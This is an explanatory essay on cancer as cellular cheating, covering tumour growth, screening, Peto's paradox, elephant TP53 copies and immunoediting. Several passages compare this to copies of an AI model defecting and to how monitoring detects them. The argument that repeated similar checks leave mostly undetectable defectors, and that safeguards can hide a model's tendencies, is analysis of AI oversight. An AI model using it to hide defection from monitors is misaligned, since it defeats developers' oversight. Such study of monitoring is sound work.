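In the first row, everyone has about 100,000 cells with one change, but only one person in 10,000 ever has a cell with all four. In the second row, cells with the first change multiply to 10 million, a tenth of the tissue, and each of them could acquire the second. This raises the expected number of cancer cells a hundredfold, and it rises another hundredfold when cells with two changes multiply too. The calculation somewhat overstates the effect, because cells born late in life have less time to change. Even so, growth can turn a negligible risk into a substantial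 one without any increase in the mutation rate.

With so many partly changed cells, a test that detects any cell with one change would be positive in everybody. A test that detects only cells with three changes would rarely be positive in the first row, and a positive result would be much more informative.

Ducasse, Arnal and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer*, note that most people have precancerous lesions or small tumours confined to where they began, in organs such as the prostate, thyroid, breast, lung and pancreas. These do not necessarily become malignant, and some tumours stay inactive for decades. Yasui and Liu cite a study that found an average of 13 precursor lesions per cubic centimetre of pancreas, which would amount to hundreds in an adult.

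### Thirty doublings before a lump

When a lineage completes all its changes, only one cell has them. If that cell's descendants all survive and keep dividing, 30 doublings produce 2³⁰, or about a billion, cells, which form a lump roughly a centimetre across. Ten more doublings produce about a trillion cells, which weigh around a kilogram and are usually fatal. Three-quarters of the doublings between the first cancer cell and a lethal mass have therefore happened by the time the tumour is a centimetre across.

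A tumour that doubles every 100 days needs about eight years to reach a centimetre and less than three more to become lethal. One that doubles every 30 days needs about two and a half years and then another ten months. These times could be considerably longer in real tumours, because many of their cells die and growth often slows as the tumour runs short of blood.

Better scanners help less than one might expect. A scanner that can detect a lump half as wide finds the tumour at an eighth of the volume, three doublings earlier. Detection is then earlier by 300 days for the slower tumour but only 90 for the faster one.

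### Dating tumours by their mutations

The mutations that a tumour's cells have inherited are a partial record of its history. Yachida, Jones and colleagues (2010), in *Distant Metastasis Occurs Late during the Genetic Evolution of Pancreatic Cancer*, used this record to estimate when cancer had begun in seven people who died with metastases, the secondary tumours that form when cancer cells settle in other organs. On average, 64% of a patient's mutations appeared in every sample from that patient, so they had occurred before the tumour branched. The rest appeared in only some samples.

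To turn mutations into years, the team also needed to know how quickly the cells divided. They stained for Ki67, a protein found in dividing cells, and detected it in 0.4% of normal duct cells and 16.3% of cancer cells in the metastases. A mathematical model then produced these average times:

| Interval | Estimated years |
|---|---|
| First driver mutation to the founding cell of the invasive tumour | 11.7 |
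| Founding cell to the cell that started the metastasis | 6.8 |
| Start of the metastasis to death | 2.7 |

The total is about 21 years. Most patients with this cancer are diagnosed only in the last two, so the detection lag is around 19 years. The lineages that later spread were already large during that time. In one patient, the original tumour contained several of them, each with more than 100 million cells. Yachida and colleagues concluded that doctors have at least a decade to find the disease while it is still curable.

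That window may be less useful than it sounds, because during much of the first interval the lineage is one precursor lesion among hundreds. *Cell Dissemination in Pancreatic Cancer* reports that more than 90% of the earliest lesions already have a driver mutation in the gene *KRAS*, although low-grade lesions are clinically benign. Doctors would need a test to tell the dangerous lesion from the others, but Yachida and colleagues found no consistent genetic signature even in the lineages that later spread.

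Researchers also disagree about the second interval. According to *Cancer Stem Cells, EMT, and Developmental Pathway Activation in Pancreatic Tumors*, experiments that traced labelled cells in mice suggest that pancreatic cancer cells leave the tumour early. However, the mice may not represent the human disease, and a cell that reaches the bloodstream may never start a new tumour. *Genomic control of metastasis* describes evidence from patients with colorectal, breast and lung cancer that spread can begin early in these cancers too. If so, the most dangerous cells might already have left a small tumour by the time a surgeon removes it.

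*The evolutionary history of 2,658 cancers* (Gerstung, Jolly and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed the order of mutations across 38 types of cancer. Mutations present throughout a tumour are generally early, while those in only part of it are late. The review *Decoding human cancer with whole genome sequencing* summarises the results as showing that the first driver mutation often occurred years or even decades before diagnosis. It adds that immune attack and competition between clones can remove whole lineages of cells and so distort the timeline. The dates are less certain than the order, because mutations may accumulate faster in a tumour than in healthy tissue. Even so, long delays before detection clearly occur in cancers other than pancreatic cancer.

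### What screening catches and what it misses

According to *Cancer evolution*, early detection has reduced deaths from several types of cancer, including lung, breast, bladder and colorectal cancer. Surgery alone can cure many early tumours, and they may also respond better to treatment because their cells are more alike.

The National Lung Screening Trial, an American study that published its main results in 2011, randomly assigned about 53,000 current and former heavy smokers to three yearly low-dose CT scans or three yearly chest X-rays. The CT group had 247 deaths from lung cancer per 100,000 person-years, 20% fewer than the 309 in the X-ray group. Most people in the trial who died of lung cancer would therefore presumably have died of it with either test.

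About 24% of the CT scans were positive, but 96% of those positives were false alarms. The CT group had 1,060 lung cancers, 649 of them found after a positive scan and 44 after a negative one. The other 367 were in people who had missed a scan or whose screening had ended.

Cancers that appear between scans tend to be fast-growing. Suppose a scan can detect a tumour when it is one centimetre across and the patient notices symptoms when it is three. Its volume grows 27-fold between those sizes, which takes almost five doublings. If it doubles every 100 days, the interval lasts about 475 days and a yearly scan is certain to fall within it. If it doubles every 30 days, the interval is only about 143 days, and the chance of a scan falling within it is about 39%. Screening therefore finds a disproportionate number of slow tumours, which also leave the most time for treatment.

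Some slow tumours would never have caused harm. Doctors call their discovery overdiagnosis, and it may lead to an unnecessary operation. In the lung trial, the CT group initially had 119 more cancers than the X-ray group, which might have been a sign of overdiagnosis. After about eleven years the totals were 1,701 in the CT group and 1,681 in the X-ray group, so most of the extra cases were probably cancers that the scans had found early. Thyroid cancer in South Korea is a much clearer example of overdiagnosis. Ultrasound examinations became common there, and the rate of diagnosis rose about fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011, while deaths hardly changed.

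Partial defectors therefore usually appear first and in large numbers. But they give a usable warning only if enough steps remain, the lineage grows slowly compared with the interval between tests, and the test can distinguish it from the many lineages that will go no further. Partly changed cells are also abundant because cells inherit changes, so a cell with three changes can get the first two from its ancestors. An AI instance normally passes nothing to the next one unless it leaves notes or files that the next one reads. If a serious defection by an AI copy required several unlikely conditions, they would usually have to occur together in a single run.

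## Elephants and whales: policing in bodies with many more cells

Large animals apparently do not get more cancer than small ones, although a body with more cells should expect more cheaters if the risk per cell is the same. The epidemiologist Richard Peto noticed this in the 1970s, and biologists now call it Peto's paradox. According to *Peto's Paradox* (Tollis, Boddy and Maley, 2017), he had been studying mice exposed to benzpyrene, a carcinogen, and had found that their risk of cancer rose with the length of exposure. He then wondered why humans, who have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, do not have a vastly higher chance of cancer.

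### A mouse and an elephant

A striped grass mouse weighs about 51 grams and lives for at most 4.5 years. An elephant weighs about 4,800 kilograms and can live for 65 years. If their cells are about the same size, the elephant has some 94,000 times as many, and they have 14 times as long to turn cancerous. If every cell had the same yearly risk, an elephant that lived its full span would get about 1.36 million times as much cancer as the mouse. If one mouse in 100 developed a cancer, each elephant would develop about 13,600. The several-step model predicts an even larger gap, because in it each cell's risk rises more than proportionally with age.

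Within a species, cancer risk does rise with size. Taller people get cancer more often than shorter people, as Lynch (2025) notes in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, and the same is true of larger dogs. Tall and short people have much the same defences, so having more cells means more chances for cancer to start. Large species must therefore have a lower risk per cell than small ones.

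### How a damaged cell stops itself

Much of the policing happens inside the cell. Human cells constantly make p53, the protein that the gene *TP53* encodes, but a second protein, MDM2, marks it for destruction, so very little accumulates. When a DNA molecule breaks, sensor proteins attach to the break and activate enzymes that modify p53 so that MDM2 can no longer bind to it properly. p53 then accumulates and switches on other genes, including one for p21, a protein that blocks the enzymes a cell needs to divide. This gives the cell time to repair the break.

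If the repair works, p53 returns to its usual level and the cell can divide again. *The occurrence of cancer in vertebrates* describes a threshold of stress beyond which p53 instead triggers apoptosis, or cell suicide. Proteins make holes in the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, and the contents that leak out activate enzymes that cut up the cell. A damaged cell may also enter senescence, in which it stays alive but never divides again. Either way, the cell can't pass on any dangerous mutation to new cells. Aktipis and colleagues add that excessive division can itself trigger apoptosis or senescence.

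Telomeres separately limit how many times a cell can divide. These stretches of repeated DNA protect the ends of the chromosomes, and they get shorter at each division because the copying machinery cannot reach the end of a strand. Human connective-tissue cells in a laboratory dish divide about 50 times. By then some telomeres are so short that the cell responds to them as it would to broken DNA, and p53 permanently halts division. The enzyme telomerase can rebuild telomeres, and although it is switched off in most human body cells, around nine in ten human cancers have switched it back on.

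A limit of fifty divisions can keep a tumour from reaching a billion cells, or about a centimetre across, because many tumour cells die. If none died, 30 doublings would be enough. If 40% of the new cells die in each round of division, each round multiplies the total by 1.2 instead of 2, and reaching a billion cells takes about 114 rounds. Most lineages would run out of telomere long before that. Body size seems to affect whether a species has this limit. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* that rodent species weighing over 10 kilograms suppress telomerase in their body cells, whereas mice keep it active.

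### Twenty copies of *TP53*

A person normally has two working copies of *TP53*, one from each parent. People born with only one have Li-Fraumeni syndrome and a lifetime cancer risk of more than 90%. Abegglen, Caulin and colleagues (2015), in *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants*, found that African elephants have 40 copies of the gene, 20 from each parent. In each set of 20, one is the ordinary gene and the other 19 are retrogenes, descended from an RNA message that an ancestor's cell copied back into its DNA.

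The team exposed white blood cells to radiation and measured how many died in response within 18 hours. The average was 2.7% in ten people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, 7.2% in ten healthy people and 14.6% in an African elephant, which they tested three times. Elephant and human cells had similar numbers of DNA breaks, so the elephant cells were more likely to die from the same amount of damage. Cells from six Asian elephants also died about twice as often as human cells. Elephants have 20 times as many copies of the gene as people do but only about twice the cell death, which suggests that most of the extra copies add little.

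Even so, Abegglen and colleagues argued that a twofold difference could be enough. They calculated that an elephant, with about 100 times as many cells as a human, needs a mutation rate only 2.17 times lower to cancel out the extra risk. The difference is so small because a cell needs several mutations to become cancerous. If it needs six, its chance of acquiring them all is proportional to the sixth power of the mutation rate, and 2.17⁶ is about 104.

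Doubling cell suicide may not halve the effective mutation rate. In the experiment, about 93% of the human cells and 85% of the elephant cells did not die in response to the radiation. If the extra deaths had struck damaged cells at random, the elephant would have about 8% fewer mutated survivors, not 50% fewer. The explanation works only if the extra deaths fall mainly on cells with dangerous mutations.

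Comparing elephants with humans alone also can't show which response is unusual. Sulak, Fong and colleagues (2016), in *TP53 copy number expansion*, therefore compared elephants with hyraxes, aardvarks and armadillos, which are closer relatives. Elephant cells generally activated p53 and died by apoptosis at lower doses of DNA-damaging drugs. Suppressing the retrogenes in elephant cells weakened the p53 response, and adding one retrogene to mouse cells strengthened it and slightly increased cell death. That retrogene makes a shortened protein that can't switch on genes by itself, but it attaches to ordinary p53 and may protect it from MDM2. Researchers have found signs of activity in at least five of the 19 retrogenes, and Sulak and colleagues allow that the total may have grown partly by chance.

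The history of the copies fits the idea that they helped elephants become large. The first retrogene appeared about 64 million years ago in an ancestor that elephants share with hyraxes and manatees, and the number began rising quickly about 40 million years ago, as the ancestors of elephants grew larger. The American mastodon, which split from the elephant line about 25 million years ago, had between three and eight retrogenes, and mammoths had about 14. But many other things changed in the lineage over that time, so the match is only suggestive.

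Extra p53 can also be harmful. In one experiment that Sulak and colleagues describe, male mice with 15 additional copies were almost infertile because most of their developing sperm cells self-destructed. Other mice with too much p53 activity grew slowly and aged early. Yet mice with one or two extra copies under normal control resisted tumours, aged normally and stayed fertile. Elephants may have avoided most of the harm because their retrogenes lost the ability to switch on genes before multiplying. *How elephants beat cancer*, a commentary on the work, lists the harm from extra copies among the unanswered questions.

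### How many elephants die of cancer?

Abegglen and colleagues examined records of 644 captive elephants and found that 20 (3.1%) had died of cancer or been put down because of it. Allowing for deaths without a precise cause raised the estimate to 4.8%, compared with 11–25% in humans.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. About two-thirds of the elephants died before the age of 36, many in accidents or fights, so they never reached the ages at which cancer is most common. Of the 43 that reached 56 or more, 26 had no specific cause of death recorded. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* cites a later study that found no malignant tumours in 35 African elephants. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if 8% of elephants had such tumours, a sample of 35 would contain none about 5% of the time.

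Asian elephants have roughly as many *TP53* retrogenes as African ones, but *Aging* reports that they appear to develop both benign and malignant tumours more often than savanna elephants, so the number of copies cannot alone explain cancer risk. The cancer biologist Mel Greaves points out in Scientific American's *How Elephants Stay Cancer-Free* (2015) that large animals have a slower metabolism and that their cells divide less often, which would reduce their risk even without better policing.

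### Whales and the mutation rates of 16 mammals

Bowhead whales can weigh over 80 tonnes and live for more than 200 years, but Sulak and colleagues found no extra copies of *TP53* in their genome. Firsanov, Zacher and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for improved DNA repair in the long-lived bowhead whale*, found that bowhead cells in the laboratory needed fewer cancer-promoting changes than human cells to turn malignant, the opposite of what they had expected. However, the whale cells repaired broken DNA more often and more accurately than the cells of other mammals, and they acquired fewer mutations. They also contained large amounts of a protein called CIRBP. Adding the whale version to human cells improved their DNA repair, and fruit flies with extra CIRBP lived longer and withstood radiation better.

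Elephants and bowheads therefore seem to have evolved different defences. A damaged elephant cell is more likely to die, while a damaged bowhead cell is more likely to recover and keep functioning. These results come from cells in dishes, and there are no good figures on cancer in wild bowheads. Whales do get cancer. It accounted for 27% of deaths among beluga whales in Canada's heavily polluted St Lawrence estuary, in a study that Sulak and colleagues cite.

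*Peto’s paradox revisited* explains that Peto had assumed normal human cells accumulate more mutations than normal mouse cells. *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals* (Cagan, Baez-Ortega and colleagues, 2022) checked this by sequencing 208 crypts, tiny pits in the lining of the gut, from 16 species. All the cells in a crypt descend from one recent stem cell, so they share its mutations. Mouse cells gained about 796 single-letter mutations a year and human cells about 47. Cells generally mutated more slowly in longer-lived species, and the totals at the end of a typical life differed only about threefold across the 16 species.

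This could explain much of the lifespan half of the paradox, but not the half about size. Giraffes and naked mole-rats both live for about 25 years, and their cells gain 99 and 93 mutations a year respectively, but a giraffe weighs over 20,000 times as much. If cancer needs six changes, offsetting the giraffe's extra cells would require making each change about five times less likely (20,000^(1/6) is about 5.2). Since the giraffe's mutation rate is no lower, the reduction would have to come from something else, such as more cell suicide, stricter limits on division or better immune attack.

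### Did these defences evolve because of cancer?

An animal with fewer mutations benefits in many ways besides avoiding cancer. In *The Elephant and the Spandrel*, Compton, Ågren and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers have been too quick to treat features such as the elephant's extra *TP53* genes as adaptations against tumours. In their view, selection favoured general upkeep of the body in large, long-lived species, and less cancer was one of the by-products, which evolutionary biologists call spandrels.

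Part of Compton and colleagues' case is that the genes have many other functions. Versions of *TP53* occur in choanoflagellates, the single-celled relatives of animals, and the gene helps flatworms regenerate. Plants have versions of the retinoblastoma gene *RB1* and the breast cancer gene *BRCA1*, even though tumours do plants relatively little harm. They also point out that a large animal needs many cell divisions just to grow up. Frequent mutations would damage the embryo long before they caused cancer in an adult, and selection acts strongly on embryos.

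Both explanations predict stronger defences in larger and longer-lived species, so the evidence from elephants can't easily separate them. General upkeep seems the better explanation for low mutation rates, because every tissue benefits from them. It less obviously explains a lower threshold for cell suicide, which kills cells that might have recovered, although Compton and colleagues count this as upkeep too. The number of cheaters that survive doesn't depend on why the defences evolved.

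### Do larger species get more cancer after all?

All of this work assumes that cancer does not rise with body size across species. Vincze, Colchero and colleagues tested this assumption in *Cancer risk across mammals* (2021), using records of 110,148 adult zoo animals from 191 species, including post-mortem reports on 11,840 of them. The share that died of cancer ranged from zero in 47 species to 57% in the kowari, a small Australian marsupial. Rates were especially high in carnivores and low in hoofed animals such as antelopes.

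Body mass explained less than 1% of the variation between species. In the model, each doubling of mass lowered the risk of dying of cancer by about 3%, from 3.8% for a one-kilogram species to 2.9% for a species of about a tonne. If every cell carried the same risk, the species' risk should have risen about a thousandfold over that range. Doubling life expectancy raised the risk by about a third, for example from 2.8% to 3.7%. Neither effect was statistically significant.

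In contrast, two studies published in 2025 found more tumours in larger species. *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates*, whose first author, Zachary Compton, also led the spandrel paper, used 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, by Butler, Baker and colleagues, analysed 263 species from the same broad groups. It also found that lineages in which body size had evolved quickly had less cancer than their size would predict, which would fit the idea that their defences had also improved.

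| Study | Species | What it counted | Effect of greater body mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincze and colleagues | 191 mammals | Deaths to which cancer contributed | Slight decrease, not significant |
| *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* | 292 vertebrates | Tumours found after death, fatal or not | Increase; for malignant tumours, only after allowing for length of pregnancy |
| Butler and colleagues | 263 vertebrates | Benign and malignant tumours | Increase |

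The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes, tumours and deaths from cancer. Large animals might develop more tumours without dying of them more often, perhaps because a tumour of a given size does less harm in a bigger body. Dujon and colleagues reanalysed the data from Vincze and colleagues and from *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* with a single statistical method, and the results still differed. Among mammals, malignant tumours were more common in larger species, but deaths from cancer were less common.

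The choice of species and adjustments also matters. The heaviest species in Vincze and colleagues' data weighed about 1,500 kilograms, so the data included no elephants. Large mammals tend to have long pregnancies, and *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* found less cancer in species with long pregnancies. Comparing species with pregnancies of similar length can therefore reveal an effect of mass that the raw figures hide. It is debatable whether this should count as the effect of size, since large mammals do tend to have long pregnancies.

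Samples were also small. Both mammal datasets had a median of about 40 post-mortems per species and a minimum of 20. If 10% of a species had cancer, 20 post-mortems would find none about 12% of the time (0.9^20). Dujon and colleagues therefore gave wide margins of uncertainty for all their estimates. All the animals also lived in zoos, where they had unusual diets, less exercise and protection from predators.

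The 2025 studies are good evidence against the version of Peto's paradox in which body size makes no difference to cancer risk. But Peto's puzzle was that cancer risk differs much less between species than cell numbers do, and nobody has overturned that. Dujon and colleagues note that even where earlier studies found a significant effect of size, cancer became only a few per cent more common between animals weighing a few grams and those weighing tonnes.

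### More copies without proportionally more defectors

Elephants show that the rate of defection per unit can be much lower in a larger group, so running more copies of an AI model may not produce proportionally more visible defections. If 1,000 copies produced one visible defection a month, 100,000 copies would produce 100 a month at the same rate per copy, and people would soon learn that something was wrong. But if the company improved its safeguards as it ran more copies, the number of visible defections might hardly rise.

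Elephants acquired their defences against cancer through selection among whole animals over tens of millions of years. Adding copies of an AI model doesn't produce similar defences, because every copy has the same weights. Developers have to retrain the model or improve the monitoring themselves. They can do this in months, but they need to know what to correct, whereas natural selection works without anyone understanding the fault.

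Developers may also need a bigger improvement than the elephant did. Making each of six changes needed for cancer about half as likely can offset a hundredfold increase in cells. If an AI copy needs only one unlikely condition to defect, developers would have to make that condition 100 times rarer to offset a hundredfold increase in copies.

Policing inside the cell also removes evidence. A damaged cell that kills itself makes the body safer but leaves nothing for a doctor to find. Similarly, safeguards that made AI copies abandon a harmful action before anyone could see it would prevent harm, but developers would have fewer signs that the model tended to attempt it.

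## Immune surveillance and contagious cancers: the cheaters that escape notice

When a damaged cell fails to stop dividing or kill itself, immune cells may still destroy it, but they must first tell it apart from its neighbours. This is harder than recognising a bacterium, because a tumour cell descends from the body's own cells and makes nearly all the same proteins. The immune system therefore mainly attacks tumours that look unusual, and the tumours doctors eventually find are often ones it recognised poorly.

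### How T cells recognise an altered cell

Most cells constantly break down some of their own proteins and display the fragments on their surface, where passing immune cells can touch them. A molecular pump that includes the protein TAP1 carries the fragments, typically eight to ten amino acids long, into a compartment where they attach to molecules called MHC class I, which then hold them on the cell's surface.

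Each killer T cell, a type of white blood cell, carries receptors of a single shape. The body destroys most developing T cells whose receptors fit fragments of its normal proteins. The survivors generally ignore healthy cells but may bind to a fragment of a virus or of a mutated protein. Researchers call the mutated fragment a neoantigen. As *Immune Microenvironment in Tumor Progression* describes, a killer T cell usually cannot attack until a dendritic cell, another type of immune cell, collects the fragment from the tumour and displays it to the T cell. The activated T cell then multiplies, and its descendants kill cells that carry the fragment. T cells also release interferon gamma, a signal that makes tumour cells display more fragments.

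A cell can escape this system if it has no mutation that produces a recognisable fragment, or if it loses one that it had. It can also escape by making too little TAP1 or MHC class I, so that few fragments of any kind reach its surface. *Tumor immunotherapy* lists the loss of recognisable proteins and of MHC class I among the changes that let tumour cells avoid killer T cells.

### From surveillance to immunoediting

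The physician Paul Ehrlich suggested in 1909 that the immune system suppresses cancers, and the immunologist Macfarlane Burnet later developed the idea under the name immunosurveillance, according to *25 Years of Cancer Immunoediting*. Most researchers abandoned it after experiments showed that nude mice, which have no thymus and so should lack T cells, developed no more tumours than normal mice. Nude mice later turned out to have some working T cells, so the experiments had not been a fair test of the idea.

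In 2001 Robert Schreiber of Washington University in St Louis and his colleagues proposed a broader theory, immunoediting, in which the immune system's response to a tumour can have three outcomes. In elimination, immune cells destroy the altered cells before anyone can detect them. In equilibrium, some altered cells survive but immune cells keep them from increasing, a state that can last for years or decades, according to *Novel strategies for cancer immunotherapy*. In escape, cells that the immune system recognises poorly, or that suppress its response, grow into a detectable tumour. A tumour may pass through equilibrium before it escapes.

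### Tumours raised with and without immunity

The main evidence for elimination and escape comes from Shankaran and colleagues (2001), in *IFNgamma and lymphocytes prevent primary tumour development and shape tumour immunogenicity*. They bred mice without a working *RAG2* gene, which T cells and antibody-making B cells need in order to develop. They injected these mice and normal mice with methylcholanthrene, a chemical that causes cancer.

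Washington University's summary of the work, *FOUR KEY FINDINGS*, reports that tumours developed in 58% of the mice without T and B cells but in only 19% of the normal mice. Roughly half of the mice that could not respond to interferon gamma developed tumours. In mice with both defects the figure was 72%, not significantly higher than with one defect alone, so the team inferred that T and B cells and interferon gamma protect the animal partly through the same mechanism. Without the carcinogen, all 12 mice lacking T and B cells had tumours after 15 months, and half of them had cancer. Two of the 11 normal mice had tumours, both benign.

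The team then transplanted tumours from both groups into healthy mice that had never received the carcinogen. Every tumour from a normal mouse grew, but the new hosts rejected 8 of the 20 tumours from mice without T and B cells. *Cancer immunotherapy in progress* reports that both kinds of tumour grew equally well in hosts without T and B cells, so the tumours from normal mice were harder for a healthy immune system to recognise, not simply more vigorous.

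Some of these hard-to-recognise tumours made little TAP1. When the researchers restored it, healthy mice rejected the transplants, but mice without T and B cells did not. The immune system could therefore destroy such tumours once more protein fragments reached the surface of their cells.

*A summary of two independent MCA induction immunoediting experiments* reports a much larger series of transplants, which also included tumours from mice without natural killer cells. These immune cells can attack without recognising a particular fragment.

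| Where the tumour first grew | Healthy hosts in which it grew, experiment 1 | Healthy hosts in which it grew, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal mice | 84 of 87 (97%) | 35 of 35 (100%) |
| Mice without T and B cells | 77 of 120 (64%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Mice without T, B and natural killer cells | 61 of 132 (46%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |

The weaker the immune system in which a tumour had developed, the more often a healthy mouse rejected it. All 145 transplants into mice with defective immunity grew.

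Other experiments have given less clear results. In *Cross-presentation of dead cell-associated antigens shapes the neoantigenic landscape of tumor immunity*, healthy mice controlled or rejected 13 of 19 tumour cell lines from mice without T and B cells, compared with 11 of 26 lines from normal mice. The difference is in the expected direction, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.80 to 9.18) includes 1, which would mean no difference. Healthy mice also controlled or rejected 16 of 24 lines from mice lacking a receptor that helps dendritic cells use material from dead cells. Weakening one step of recognition may therefore have nearly as large an effect as removing T and B cells entirely.

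In *A critical analysis of the tumour immunosurveillance controversy for 3-MCA-induced sarcomas*, Schreiber and Podack (2009; a different Schreiber) report that results with this carcinogen have conflicted since the 1970s over whether mice with poor immunity develop more tumours. One alternative explanation is that the immune system walls off the injected chemical, which would prevent some tumours without the immune system recognising tumour cells. That could account for the gap between 19% and 58%, but it doesn't explain why healthy mice reject tumours from one group more often than from the other.

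### Policing changes which cheaters remain

Immune attack can have this effect without changing any individual cell. Tumours, and the cells within them, already differ in how many fragments they display that T cells can recognise. T cells kill mainly the cells they recognise, and the survivors pass on whatever made them hard to recognise.

Suppose 1,000 small tumours arise in a group of people, and T cells can recognise 900 of them. If the T cells destroy 95% of those 900, 45 remain, along with the 100 that T cells cannot recognise. The unrecognisable tumours now make up 69% of the total, up from 10%, although their number has not changed.

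Repeating the same kind of policing would then achieve little, removing about 43 of the 45 recognisable tumours and none of the other 100. A check that relied on an unrelated feature and also caught 95% would leave only about seven of the 145. Natural killer cells provide a partly independent check, because they tend to attack cells that display too little MHC class I. A cell that hides all its fragments from T cells may therefore become more vulnerable to natural killer cells.

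The number of hidden cells can also rise. When T cells kill the recognisable cells in a tumour, the others gain space and nutrients. A tumour that survives attack for years has more time to produce new mutants, and T cells will spare any they fail to recognise.

Immune policing still clearly protected the mice. Tumours developed in 58 of every 100 mice without T and B cells, but in only 19 of every 100 normal mice. If healthy mice would reject 40% of those 58 tumours, about 35 could still have grown. Since only 19 did, immunity apparently prevented some of the hard-to-recognise tumours too, perhaps by destroying them while they were very small. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 transplants, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

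People with weak immune systems, including people with AIDS and transplant patients on long-term immunosuppressive drugs, also get more tumours. Viruses cause some of these cancers, so part of the benefit of a healthy immune system must come from controlling viruses rather than from recognising tumour cells.

Tumour cells can escape the immune system without planning to. A mutation that reduces what a cell displays on its surface can occur whether or not T cells are present, but it spreads when they are present because T cells kill the cells without it. Salzet notes that some tumour cells can also switch reversibly between states without a new mutation.

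### The same selection in patients

The evidence from people is less direct, because doctors cannot grow tumours in them with and without immunity. *Neoantigen quality predicts immunoediting in survivors of pancreatic cancer* tracked how 70 pancreatic cancers evolved over ten years. Long-term survivors had stronger T cell activity in their original tumours. When their cancer returned, it had fewer mutations that T cells could recognise, despite having had more time to accumulate mutations.

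*Personalized neoantigen vaccine and pembrolizumab in advanced hepatocellular carcinoma* describes one trial patient with liver cancer who received a vaccine against 29 neoantigens from the tumour, together with a drug that releases a brake on T cells. By week 18 the liver tumour had shrunk by 59%, but a new tumour had appeared in an adrenal gland. The patient's T cells had responded to nine of the 29 neoantigens, and strongly to four. The new tumour lacked all four, although it shared 16 other neoantigens with the original.

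None of the four was a recognisable driver mutation. They exposed the cells to attack but apparently did not make them grow, so a lineage without them could be just as dangerous. The adrenal tumour may have lost the four mutations or branched off before they arose, but either way the treatment would have favoured it.

Cells cannot display MHC class I without the gene *B2M*. *Resistance to checkpoint blockade therapy through inactivation of antigen presentation* describes a patient whose cancer responded to immunotherapy for more than six months and then progressed. The researchers followed 248 mutations across six biopsies, looking for any that were common in the tumour during progression but not while the treatment was working. Only mutations in *B2M* fitted that pattern. This is one patient, but the change would protect a tumour cell against T cells regardless of which fragment they recognised.

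### Tumours that the immune system holds in check

Escape produces a tumour, but a doctor would not normally notice equilibrium. Schreiber, Mark Smyth and their colleagues looked for equilibrium in mice, in work described in Washington University's *Immune system can drive cancers into dormant state* (2007). They gave the mice a low dose of methylcholanthrene. Wylie's *Editing cancer with the immune system* (2008) explains that 15–20% of the mice soon developed tumours, and the team excluded them. Some of the others had small lumps at the injection site that did not grow.

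After 200 days, the team gave half of the remaining mice antibodies that disabled their T cells and interferon gamma, and gave the other half a control antibody. About 50% of the mice with disabled immunity developed full tumours where the lumps had been, compared with only a few of the controls. Some tumours still emerged when the researchers waited as long as 400 days, a large part of a mouse's life, before disabling immunity.

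These were probably not new tumours that T cells would normally have eliminated at once, because the carcinogen no longer seemed to be starting any. The same treatment changed nothing in mice that already lacked T and B cells, according to *Lessons from Cancer Immunoediting in Cutaneous Melanoma*. The stable lumps also contained abnormal cells that could form tumours in mice without immunity. A healthy immune system could still recognise these cells easily, but it had much more difficulty with cells from the few lumps that eventually escaped without any treatment. This suggests that selection for cells that were harder to recognise was still under way while the lumps looked stable.

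Smyth described similar results in mice prone to cancer because they had only one working copy of the p53 gene. About 60% of them developed tumours within 750 days. The team treated the rest in the same way and examined them after up to 200 more days. They found tumours in 6 of the 25 mice with disabled immunity and in 1 of the 26 controls. The numbers are small, but the mice received no carcinogen, so the result can't be explained by how the body handles an injected chemical.

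There are hints of equilibrium in people too. *Fatal melanoma transferred in a donated kidney 16 years after melanoma surgery* (MacKie, Reid and Junor, 2003) describes a woman who received a kidney in May 1998. In late 1999, a routine scan showed a lump in her breast, and doctors diagnosed breast cancer. She then developed pain and swelling around the kidney and two lumps under her skin. She had melanoma from the donor, and it killed her. The donor had had a melanoma removed 16 years before the transplant, and doctors had considered the donor free of cancer. The longest interval in any earlier case had been eight years. CBS News reported that a second person who received an organ from the same donor also developed melanoma but recovered.

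According to HospiMedica's *Two Transplant Patients Develop Melanoma from Donor* (2003), the doctors attributed the cancers to melanoma cells that had been dormant in the donor's kidneys and grew when the recipients took drugs to suppress their immune systems. This fits the mouse experiments but doesn't prove that the donor's immune system had been restraining the cells. They may have been dormant for some other reason, and the drugs also stopped the recipients from rejecting them as foreign tissue. Either way, living cancer cells went undetected for at least 16 years.

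Such transfers are rare but dangerous. *Melanoma in Organ Transplant Recipients* cites a review of 17 donors whose organs went to 44 people. Of those recipients, 35 developed melanoma and 24 died of it. Doctors are more likely to publish cases in which a recipient becomes ill, so the true risk from an affected donor may be lower.

### Cancers that spread between animals

A tumour normally dies with its host. In a few species, however, living cancer cells pass from one animal to another and keep growing, so the lineage outlives its first host by years or even millennia. *The devil is in the details* (Storfer, Hohenlohe and colleagues, 2018) lists four examples, including a tumour in dogs and one in a laboratory population of hamsters. Cancer passes between people almost only through a transplant or from a mother to her fetus.

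MHC molecules are a large part of the reason. They vary so much between individuals that T cells usually strongly attack tissue from another animal, as they do a poorly matched organ transplant. A contagious cancer must avoid this reaction in every new host.

Canine transmissible venereal tumour spreads between dogs mainly during mating. Geneticists estimate that it began in a single dog several thousand years ago. While the tumour is growing, its cells display little MHC class I. In some dogs they later display more, and the immune system clears the tumour. Vets described the disease in the early nineteenth century, but geneticists did not confirm until 2006 that the tumours in different dogs were all one clone.

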